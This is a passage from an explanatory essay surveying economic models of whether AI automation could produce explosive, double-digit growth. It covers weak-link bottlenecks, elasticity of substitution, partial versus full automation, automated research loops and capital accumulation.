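The figures have changed from draft to draft. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put income 19 per cent above trend in 2060, and warned that their reliance on ChatGPT to measure automation was the key "weak link" in the results. By March the figure was 13 per cent, and in Jones's May slides it was 15. In the computer-industry simulation, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 per cent in March to 13 per cent in the slides, which call the simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of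 transistors on a chip. A later draft, discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), keeps the 13 per cent and lowers σ to 0.2.

### Double-digit growth inside the slow-growth model

Jones and Tonetti's simulations weaken the argument that bottlenecks rule out double-digit growth. In both sets of March results, σ is 0.3 and people improve at the same slow rate. Growth reaches 2.5 per cent in one set and nearly 10 per cent in the other, because machines in the other set improve faster and so take over tasks faster. A low σ slows growth, but the forecast of 2.5 per cent also depends on automation continuing at roughly its historical pace. Other theorists have found much the same. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

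Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix. The fast one is hard to believe because computer manufacturing improved so quickly through engineers fitting more and more transistors onto a chip, and nobody has found an equivalent for plumbing or childcare. The slow one is also hard to believe because it assumes that AI will affect the pace of automation no more than the average technology since 1950, yet Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

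The fixed list of tasks is also open to question. Jones and Tonetti defend it by arguing that when every task is essential, adding a new one can easily reduce output, because it can hold up the rest. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks, and say it was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

The fixed list of tasks could bias the results in either direction. If new tasks mostly need people, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, the human share of tasks falls more slowly than in the simulations, and growth should be slower. If AI instead leads to new products that machines make from start to finish, households may spend their savings on those products rather than on health care and education, which would make the Baumol effect weaker than the model implies. Cars and steel attracted spending this way for decades as their prices fell.

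### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas point out that even a souped-up version of the Solow model, the growth model that undergraduates learn, produces a short-lived explosion if machines replace labour and the other numbers look reasonable. Their objection is that such models rely on five conditions, all of which must hold in the real economy. Moll and Imas list them as follows:

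- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition about spending is the weak-link argument in another form. Moll and Imas say the condition fails if people want things that machines can't fully produce, and they mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods". Buyers of relational goods, such as psychotherapy or live music, may want a human even if a machine performs just as well. Land is one of the scarce inputs. A house in central London would be expensive even if its design and construction were free, because most of its price is the price of the site.

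People have long worried that automation will leave too few buyers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy based on mass markets must decline once automation goes far enough, since the people who lose their wages are also the customers. This argument is not decisive, because whatever firms earn from selling machine-made goods is income for somebody, and the owners of the machines can spend it or invest it in more machines. Output falls short only if they do neither, which could well happen in a recession but is harder to imagine lasting for decades. Governments could also tax the owners and give the money to everyone else.

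Jones adds that weak links might make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits, because breaking one link in a chain can stop everything, while improving one does little good by itself. He warns that a system that outperforms every person at writing software could help someone launch a cyberattack on the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it has raised output by much.

Double-digit growth requires all five conditions at once, but meeting some of them makes others more likely. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five would be 17 per cent. Except for land and relational goods, fast and complete automation largely guarantees the spending condition, because it leaves little human-made output for spending to move to. AI that can automate the whole economy can presumably also automate research.

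Not every condition is strictly necessary, either. At σ = 0.3, raising the automated share of tasks from 81 to 95 per cent multiplies the ceiling on output by about 6.7. If output rose in step with the ceiling over 15 years, growth would average about 13.6 per cent a year even if research did not speed up, and about 15 per cent if machine work also became practically free. Even a catastrophic cyberattack that destroyed 5 per cent of a year's output would cancel only half a year of 10 per cent growth. Moll and Imas's case therefore rests mainly on how fast automation proceeds and where people spend their money.

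Moll and Imas also limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They say that measured GDP may miss part of what AI does for people's welfare. For example, Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and the gain to them could far exceed whatever it added to GDP. Moll and Imas also point out that the AI company Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario it labels "extreme".

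### Many small obstacles

Matt Clancy distrusts what growth models predict at growth rates of 20 per cent a year because of what the models leave out. In a passage that AEI quotes, he says economists try to choose simplifications that don't change the answer much. They have tested those choices in economies growing by about 2 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, many details that were safe to ignore could begin to matter, even if none of them looks like a serious obstacle by itself.

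Delays are one way this could happen. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year gets about 10 per cent bigger in five years, while one growing by 20 per cent gets about two and a half times as big. If a power line takes five years to plan and approve, the slow economy can cope, but the fast one has to order lines for the size it will be in five years or run short of electricity. The same goes for training electricians, running a clinical trial or changing a law. Jones counts organisational and political change among the possible weak links. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars raced across the desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

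People who expect explosive growth can reply that these obstacles cause a greater loss of income as growth speeds up. A country that could double its income in four years by approving power lines faster has a much stronger reason to do so than one that would gain a tenth of a per cent. Firms also find ways around bottlenecks, for instance by building data centres next to power stations. This reply works better for rules and habits than for physical processes, since more spending can't shorten a five-year study of a drug's long-term effects to one year.

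Clancy's argument also applies to forecasts of slow growth. Jones and Tonetti project the economy fifty years ahead with a model fitted to a period in which growth barely changed, and the details they leave out could speed growth up as easily as slow it down.

### Whether AI will automate work like earlier machines

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) lists several such details. Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth is very reasonable, but sees nothing in the model specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Numbers estimated from the past forty years or more may no longer hold if AI changes how research and production work.

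The difficulty of finding ideas is one such number, and Coey argues that AI could reduce it by helping scientists find, combine and build on earlier work. Suppose that after the stock of ideas doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate took four times as much research instead of eight. With the private-business numbers, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth would eventually explode instead of settling at 19 per cent. But the simplified formula puts that explosion more than a century away, and it gave too early a date for the computer industry. Easier research would change long-run growth much more than growth by 2040.

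Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that do a person's tasks and that firms can multiply by investing. Jones and Tonetti's machines already have both properties, since they can fully replace a person at an automated task and investment adds more of them. Digital workers would therefore change the results only if they could do tasks that other machines do badly or not at all, which in the model means faster automation.

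A larger omission from the simulations may be how people and machines work together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, and people get only slightly better at the tasks left to them. Coey points out that people often use AI to do a task jointly. If AI tools made nurses, electricians and managers 3 per cent better each year at the tasks that limit output, instead of 0.5 per cent, growth would rise by about 2.5 percentage points, before counting any feedback through research. That would be enough to double today's growth rate, but not to make growth explosive.

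Coey's other suggestions concern the direction of research. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, whereas firms have an incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where profits are highest. They had the same incentive in the past, however, so the historical rate of automation already includes the effect. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent research being automated ahead of the rest of the economy, or AI systems improving their own successors. Coey concedes that such extensions are vastly easier to suggest than to build, and doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be with them.

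Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The machines in Jones and Tonetti's history each did a narrow job, so engineers had to automate every new task separately, and the hardest tasks took a very long time. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems that carry over what they learn from one task to another crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, and that the data end too early to show the effect. The private-business figures stop in 2023 and the computer-industry figures in 2017.

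On this view σ soon stops mattering, because people will no longer do the tasks that limit output. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of Jones's examples the economy needs for growth, from rewiring buildings to negotiating deals. The remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy supply. The blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to the question of when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person, and expects this around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later.

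The evidence for the earlier date is much stronger for desk work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that AI systems can complete steadily longer tasks, and claims that the trend extends to physical tasks. METR's tasks mostly involve software. For robots, the post relies on two research systems that control robot arms with unusual dexterity, and on the judgement that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. Even if a robot can rewire an old house, it has to be cheap and reliable enough for customers to choose it over an electrician, and manufacturers then have to build millions.

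## The view that partial automation is enough for a burst of explosive growth

Bayesian Investor expects explosive growth because machines will soon take over the last human tasks. Other forecasters think people may keep some tasks permanently, but still expect a burst of explosive growth. Bottleneck tasks limit the level of output, but automation raises that limit. If output rises most of the way to a much higher limit within a few years, growth is very fast during those years.

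If an economy without machines automates half its tasks and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the ceiling formula implies that its output can rise fourfold. If the rise takes 10 years, growth averages 15 per cent a year. If it takes 75 years, growth averages 1.9 per cent, about what the United States has had for the past century and a half. In both cases, people end up doing the same tasks and output reaches the same level. Growth then falls back to the rate people can achieve at the remaining tasks, but the economy stays four times as large. The argument also applies to an economy that has already automated most of its work, because at this value of σ each further halving of the share of tasks done by people raises the ceiling fourfold.

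Erdil and Besiroglu count a brief period of rapid automation as one of three drivers of explosive growth. The second is that firms can expand an AI workforce quickly. The third is that a larger workforce also produces more ideas, so doubling all inputs would more than double output.

Growth averages the full 15 per cent only if the economy adjusts as fast as it automates, which means half the workforce must move to different tasks within the decade. If the displaced workers stay idle, output only doubles and growth averages 7 per cent. If they move but machines produce only ten times the original amount of each automated task, output rises 3.3-fold and growth averages 13 per cent.

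### A quarter of tasks left to people

In a debate with Clancy, Besiroglu applies the argument to an economy in which people still do a quarter of all tasks. Even then, Besiroglu says, AI could raise output tenfold to a hundredfold. Workers would crowd into the remaining tasks, and each newly automated task would make the others more valuable.

When three quarters of tasks are automated, the ceiling formula gives a maximum rise of tenfold if σ is 0.4 and a hundredfold if it is 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the maximum is sevenfold. Reaching the top of Besiroglu's range therefore requires tasks to be much easier to substitute for one another than they are in the models that produce slow growth.

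Besiroglu also estimates that, with three quarters of tasks automated, ten times as many "digital workers" might "conservatively" match the effect of doubling all human labour. In the simple task model, if people stay at their old tasks, three times as many would be enough at σ = 0.5, about ten times as many would be needed at σ = 0.34, and no number would be enough at σ of one third or below. So the estimate is conservative only if σ is above roughly 0.34 or if people also change tasks.

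Whether a rise in output counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes as well as how large it is. A tenfold rise means growth of 12 per cent a year if it takes 20 years and 8 per cent if it takes 30. Besiroglu's own definition of explosive growth requires about 20 per cent a year for a decade, which multiplies output by six, so most of a tenfold rise would have to happen within ten years to meet it.

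Besiroglu expects automation to be fast because it depends more on computing power, which firms can buy, than on engineers redesigning one process after another. At the time of the debate, in 2023, the computation used to train AI systems had been doubling about every six months. Besiroglu concluded from such trends that computing power would grow from enough to automate the first 20 per cent of tasks to enough to automate 90 per cent within a few decades.

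Raising the automated share of tasks from 20 to 90 per cent cuts the human share to an eighth of its initial level. The ceiling on output then rises about 20-fold at σ = 0.3 and 64-fold at σ = 0.5. If output keeps up with the ceiling, growth averages 16 to 23 per cent a year over 20 years, but only 10 to 15 per cent over 30. "A few decades" is therefore too vague to settle whether the growth would be explosive.

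Clancy objects that past automation also freed workers for other tasks without speeding up growth. Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete, and expects AI to accelerate it. Besiroglu also notes that China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong have all had double-digit growth. Their experience is good evidence that a country can build factories, ports and housing at that pace, but weaker evidence about growth at the technological frontier, because these economies could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere.

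### Simulations with a cap on automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests the argument by modifying Tom Davidson's 2023 model. In Davidson's model, the fraction of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far, measured by the amount of computation and adjusted for better algorithms. A large enough run automates every task. The paper caps that fraction, so AI takes over tasks as before until it reaches the cap, and then automation stops forever.

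There are good reasons to consider a cap on automation. When the startup DoNotPay planned to have AI feed live instructions to a lawyer in court, several state bar associations threatened it with criminal charges. Customers also sometimes want a person. Expensive buildings still employ doormen even though automatic doors are common.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output per year | Years of double-digit growth |
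|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | No end |
| 99% | 81% | 63 |
| 95% | 71% | 47 |
| 90% | 60% | 34 |
| 80% | 44% | 14 |
| 60% | 23% | 10 |
| 40% | 12% | 5 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

In most of these simulations, double-digit growth begins in 2037 or 2038. Those dates depend on a 2023 forecast of how quickly training runs would grow, and they are now out of date. The peak growth rates and the durations of the bursts are more useful, though they also depend on how fast training runs can grow in the model.

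A year of 30 per cent growth requires a cap between 60 and 80 per cent. If cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, as in Charles Jones's illustrative calculation, AI that could do all desk work but no physical work would fall between the 40 and 60 per cent rows, with growth peaking at 12 to 23 per cent. That would be far outside American experience, but most definitions of explosive growth would exclude at least the lower half of the range.

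There is some reason to doubt the longest bursts. Growth of 10 per cent or more a year for 47 years multiplies output at least 88-fold. With 95 per cent of tasks automated, the ceiling formula allows a 400-fold rise at σ = 0.5 but only a 72-fold rise at σ = 0.3. A burst that long therefore requires a σ above Jones and Tonetti's value, or a workforce that grows or gets better at the remaining tasks.

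The simulations also assume that AI is put to work on a task as soon as it can do it. The post suggests that a general delay in adoption might be more realistic. If every task had the same ten-year delay, the burst would come ten years later. If some firms adopted AI at once and others took decades, the same gain would be spread over more years and the peak would be lower.

A second set of simulations has no cap, but includes a "long tail" of tasks that are much harder to automate than the rest. Without the long tail, growth peaks at 109 per cent and full automation comes five years after double-digit growth begins. (This peak is higher than in the table, probably because this version treats early automation differently.) If the hardest 30 per cent of tasks need a billion times as much computation as the rest, growth still peaks at 35 per cent, and full automation comes 24 years after double-digit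 growth begins. In some runs with a long tail, growth peaks before automation is complete.

### Fifteen per cent growth by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches double-digit growth with a model in which people still do most of the work. Charles Jones also co-wrote the slow-growth simulations, and the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published the paper. The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, and make up 62 per cent of workers.

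The paper sets out three scenarios, which the authors don't regard as predictions and to which they attach no probabilities.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
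| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of all the work people did before, or almost half of cognitive work. Growth reaches 16.6 per cent (15.4 per cent on the logarithmic scale the paper uses).

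The inputs differ from those of Jones and Tonetti mainly in the pace of automation. All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI involved in 1.4 per cent of work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches about 7 per cent at the start of 2028, 17 per cent a year later and 30 per cent at the start of 2030. During 2029, machines take over about 14 per cent of the work that people were still doing when the year began. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines initially take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year, or 4 per cent with the computer-industry numbers.

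Korinek and colleagues also use a higher σ, 0.5 instead of 0.3, but this makes little difference. Under the paper's exact solution for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs at once, the extreme inputs raise GDP by about 43 per cent at σ = 0.5 and about 42 per cent at σ = 0.3. AI only slightly more than doubles productivity on the work it does, so output stays well below the ceilings at which σ would matter a great deal.

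Investment matters much more. Higher productivity by itself accounts for a 13 per cent gain in GDP. The rest comes from a capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, less the output lost to unemployment. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting capital. This response is stronger than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. The stated justification is that investors around the world finance computing equipment and firms can build it in a year or two. If the response is a third as strong, GDP rises by 21 per cent instead of 32.

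Growth of this kind would probably be brief. If the scenario's curves continued past 2030, AI would be involved in about half of all human work by 2032, then level off towards 62 per cent, the share of work that is cognitive. The economy would need robots, or some other source of growth, to keep growing that fast. A year like 2029 in the extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet on 15 per cent growth. It would fall well short of the 30 per cent test, and a few such years would not pass Besiroglu's ten-year test either.

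The model leaves out robots, recessions caused by falling demand, and government responses. The lack of government responses is a serious gap in the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 12 per cent overall and 18 per cent among cognitive workers. Governments would very likely try to slow or cushion the change.

The model also takes the improvement of AI as given, without explaining why AI would go from 1.4 to 30 per cent of work in three and a half years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and fast adoption. It also reports that some economists who commented on a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

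The scenario therefore confirms the arithmetic of the argument from speed. An ordinary task model produces 15 per cent growth, with people still doing 70 per cent of their old work unaided, if automation is fast enough and investors supply the machines. The paper's survey of 10,980 American adults can't settle how likely such automation is. When their answers are put into the model, median growth in 2030 is 5.3 per cent, and a quarter of the respondents' answers imply about 10 per cent or more.

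### Automating research alone

AI barely speeds up research in the model used by Korinek and colleagues. Research receives the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so AI raises the research budget only in proportion to GDP. In the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek is also a co-author of a paper in which automated research makes growth explode. The difference between the two begins with this equation, which both kinds of model use in some form:

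growth rate of A = ν·R^λ·A^(φ−1)

A is the stock of ideas or the quality of a technology, R is research effort, and ν is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps. When φ is below one, further progress gets harder as A rises. A permanent 1 per cent increase in R then eventually raises A by r per cent, where r = λ/(1−φ). For the economy as a whole, Korinek and colleagues put r at about 0.35.

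Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software. If the software becomes 1 per cent more efficient, the same computer chips can do 1 per cent more research. That extra research raises efficiency by a further r per cent, and the cycle repeats. As with Jones and Tonetti's Φ, the process fades if r is below one and accelerates if r is above one, but here it needs no increase in chips or people. An r of 0.35 would be far too low for acceleration, but progress may get harder more slowly in software than in other fields.

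Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of research fields. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for instance, and better chips speed up software research. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simplified case, a 1 per cent improvement in technology might lead to a further 0.7 per cent through better research tools and 0.4 per cent through larger research budgets. Either loop would fade by itself, but together they produce a further 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates.

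In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Although only a small part of the economy is automated, software research is fully automated, so the simulation doesn't show that automating most of a research field would be enough.

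The research group Forethought has made rough estimates of each loop's chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, assuming that AI can already do the research. It puts the chance at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These estimates are not independent support for the simulation, because Forethought relies on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the simulation's authors. They also concern progress in AI rather than growth in GDP.

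One objection, raised in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either could slow software progress. Adding more AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same few computing clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the need for human work as a third possible limit on AI's self-improvement. It also notes that a faster-growing economy can pay for more computing equipment and data collection, which would ease the shortages. But chip factories take years to build, so this relief would probably come too late to help much in a six-year explosion.

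Another difficulty is that more copies of an AI system may not make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which they always do. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces from a given amount of computing power at tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

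### Bottlenecks inside research

The same distinction is central to the argument that research has its own bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Developing a cancer drug, for example, can involve identifying a mutation, working out a protein's structure, finding a compound that acts on the protein, and testing it in cells, animals and people. Even if an AI system predicted protein structures perfectly, the compound would still have to be tested.

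Jones models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines so that research goes as fast as possible. A small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines receive a fifth of the money, making them 1 per cent more productive speeds up research by 0.2 per cent. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, because the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on them. Starting from that one-fifth share, if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 0.5, even infinitely good machines at the tasks already automated would make research only 56 per cent faster. If σ is 0.3, they would make it 38 per cent faster.

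Automating a larger share of tasks has a much larger effect. The maximum speed-up over a laboratory that uses only people follows the same formula as the ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5, research can therefore go up to 4 times as fast with half its tasks automated and up to 100 times as fast with 90 per cent automated.

These results are compatible with those of Davidson and colleagues, who say bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. Jones's low figures apply when AI gets better at a fixed set of research tasks. An explosion requires AI to keep taking over new tasks, including those that hold up progress. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI that improves at coding and analysis will also learn to choose good research questions, run laboratories and get results from slow experiments.

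The argument from speed can also be applied to research. Suppose machines could suddenly do an unlimited amount of work on half the research tasks in every field. With σ at 0.5, research would go four times as fast. On Korinek and colleagues' figures for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the stock of ideas would at first grow by 6.7 per cent a year instead of 1.7, and this rate would halve after eight or nine years. If machines did 90 per cent of research tasks instead, the stock of ideas would reach almost three times its normal level within five years. That would be a very large burst without full automation, but it assumes that machines take over nearly all research at once, including clinical trials, field tests and building prototypes.

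Faster research could also change which inventions firms attempt. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a firm profits from an invention until a competitor replaces it. Automating some research tasks at first encourages firms to attempt more radical inventions, because AI helps them combine ideas from distant fields. Under certain conditions, further automation pushes firms toward smaller, safer improvements, because competitors also innovate faster and each invention earns profits for less time. Technology may still advance faster overall because there are more of these improvements, but in some of the model's simulations progress slows.

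Even an explosion in software research would have little effect on GDP until AI spread to other work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 if it did no more than software does now. Most of the gain would have to come from better AI taking over tasks in offices, factories, hospitals and other laboratories. Automated research might improve AI as quickly as the extreme scenario assumes, but firms would still have to adopt it within a few years for growth to reach 15 per cent.

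## The view that growth explodes only when nearly everything is automated

A burst of growth from partial automation ends when output nears its new ceiling. Clancy thinks that, unless automation becomes far faster than ever before, growth will explode only when machines do practically everything. At that point no task would depend on a fixed supply of people, so the ceiling would disappear.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* imagines research with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper, however good the software gets. If a robot does the pipetting as well, the laboratory can double its output by doubling its machines. The split of income also changes sharply in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of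 Transformative AI* (2026), as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. AI's share eventually falls towards zero if people still do some essential tasks, while people's share falls towards zero if AI does them all.

A simple calculation shows how much the last tasks matter. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks every year, automated tasks become practically free, and displaced workers move to whatever is left. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, the ceiling formula gives these growth rates:

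| Year | Human share of tasks during the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls from 100% to 99% | 2% |
| 51 | Falls from 50% to 49% | 4% |
| 91 | Falls from 10% to 9% | 23% |
| 93 | Falls from 8% to 7% | 31% |
| 99 | Falls from 2% to 1% | 300% |

Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer people who expect automation to be slow. They argue that even if it takes a century, growth becomes extremely fast towards the end. But their answer depends on machines taking over tasks at a steady pace, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' example each step is smaller than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the hardest tasks are so much harder than the rest. At the widest gap they consider plausible, AI that can do everything takes about ten billion times as much training computation as AI that noticeably affects the economy. They expect developers to cross that gap in 30 to 40 years at the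 slowest.

### Labour that investment can buy

While production still needs people, a shortage of workers limits how much growth investment can bring. If a country adds machines without adding workers or improving its methods, each new machine adds less to output than the one before, until growth stops. Trammell and Korinek explain that rich countries have avoided this by raising each worker's productivity by about 2 per cent a year.

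A machine that can do everything a worker does removes the shortage. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call such machines "artificial labour", because they work like labour but accumulate like capital. In the simplest case, output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A·K

K is the stock of machines, including artificial workers, and A is the output that each dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into new machines, while a fraction d of the existing machines wears out. The stock therefore grows by s·Y − d·K each year. Dividing by K, and remembering that output grows at the same rate as capital, gives

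growth rate = s·A − d = s/(K/Y) − d

K/Y is the capital-output ratio, the value of machines needed to produce a dollar of output a year. In the United States it is roughly 3. With a saving rate of 20 per cent and a ratio of 3, new machines add 6.7 per cent to the stock each year. If 5 per cent of the stock wears out each year, it grows by only 1.7 per cent.

| Capital-output ratio | Growth when saving 20% | Growth when saving 40% |
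|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 75% |

Full automation lets growth continue without more people or better technology, but that growth may not be fast. It becomes explosive only if machines produce output equal to their own value within about a year, or if people save far more than they do now.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second driver of explosive growth, a fast-growing AI workforce, depends on AI workers being cheap. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculate that hardware able to match it costs around $15,000. In their model, that price and a 20 per cent saving rate produce growth of 30 per cent a year, even without technological progress. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, as some estimates suggest, each AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to about 6 per cent.

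The 30 per cent figure is sensitive to other assumptions too. It ignores wear and tear, even though the hardware price assumes that chips last three years. If a third of the chips and 5 per cent of other equipment wear out each year, growth falls to about 9 per cent. A saving rate of 40 per cent, which some East Asian countries have reached, would then raise it to about 37 per cent. The $15,000 also covers only computing, not a robot body.

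A bigger problem is the equipment that AI workers would use. In the model, firms can make up for missing equipment with more workers, and growth is fastest when each AI worker has only about $6,400 of other equipment. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, an American worker has over $400,000 worth, including buildings and vehicles. If each AI worker needed that much, the capital-output ratio would stay near 3 and growth would be below 2 per cent. Running the equipment day and night could cut the ratio to about 1, which would give growth of around 15 per cent if the equipment wore out no faster. Even with cheap AI workers, the economy would therefore need better or cheaper equipment to grow by 30 per cent a year.

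### What ideas add

Better equipment comes from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's first driver adds research to the model. Output becomes

Y = A·K^b

where A is now the level of technology. When everything that the economy can accumulate increases by 1 per cent, output rises by b per cent. In the simplest case b is one, because a second copy of every factory, machine and artificial worker doubles output. As in the models of automated research, a permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises A by r per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, from a study of the United States.

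If the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(b+r), which is about 2.5 when b is 1 and r is 0.32. When b + r is above one, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns. The extra output pays for still more machines and research, so growth keeps accelerating. With r at 0.32, this requires a b above 0.68. Today's economy falls well short because it can accumulate capital but not people. Capital receives about a third of income, so b is roughly 0.33 and b + r is about 0.65.

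The acceleration could still take decades. With b equal to one, the growth rate is s·A − d, so it rises as technology, A, improves. If growth started at 15 per cent, 5 per cent of machines wore out each year and technology improved by 2 per cent a year, A would double in 35 years and growth would reach 35 per cent. If research budgets instead grew with output at 15 per cent a year, technology would eventually improve by about 5 per cent a year and A would double in about 15 years.

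These figures assume that more research effort always produces faster progress. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell doubts this. However many engineers a factory brings in to improve its assembly line, they can achieve only so much in five minutes. But Trammell also thinks large, closely integrated AI systems might divide work better than groups of people can, so the standard model could be wrong in either direction. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They warn against high confidence because such forecasts apply growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

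### The incentive to automate bottlenecks

As automated work gets cheaper, the essential tasks that people still do become relatively more expensive, and whoever automates one of them can earn a great deal. These bottlenecks may therefore attract the investment that removes them. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually bring about full automation even if machines never improved, as long as someone could build machines able to do all work at some price. They trace the point about wages to Habakkuk (1962).

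The wait could be long, however. Suppose a robot that can do a care worker's whole job costs $300,000 a year to own and run, while the care worker earns $40,000. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes worth buying after about 100 years. If its cost also falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait is 16 years.

*Data-Driven Automation* formalises the argument with a model in which machines learn a task from data that people and machines generate by doing it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy has to keep putting resources into the tasks where data are scarce, rather than just doing more of what machines are good at. This generates the data that machines need to learn those tasks, so labour "trains its own replacement", as Farboodi, Koh and Xia put it.

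This reverses the usual role of σ, because a low value now guarantees that machines eventually take over almost every task. If σ is high and extra data stay valuable, the economy can concentrate on tasks for which it already has plenty of data and leave the others to people indefinitely. In that case, full automation follows only if what machines learn from one task helps them with others, and these links connect all tasks in the economy, directly or through other tasks.

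Farboodi and colleagues also find that the last stage of automation is slow. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40 and by year 80. When the economy can invest in more machines, growth becomes infinite at a finite date, even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the one before. Firms automate bottlenecks more slowly than would be best for the economy because they ignore the value their data will have for everyone else.

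Clancy answers the general argument by pointing out that the incentive to automate bottlenecks has always existed. That incentive may well explain which tasks inventors try to automate, but it can't by itself explain why automation would speed up. A speedup requires AI to lower the cost of automating an additional task. General-purpose systems that learn from data might do this, as Besiroglu and Bayesian Investor expect, but *Data-Driven Automation* assumes rather than shows that machines can learn any task from enough data.

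### New goods and measured growth

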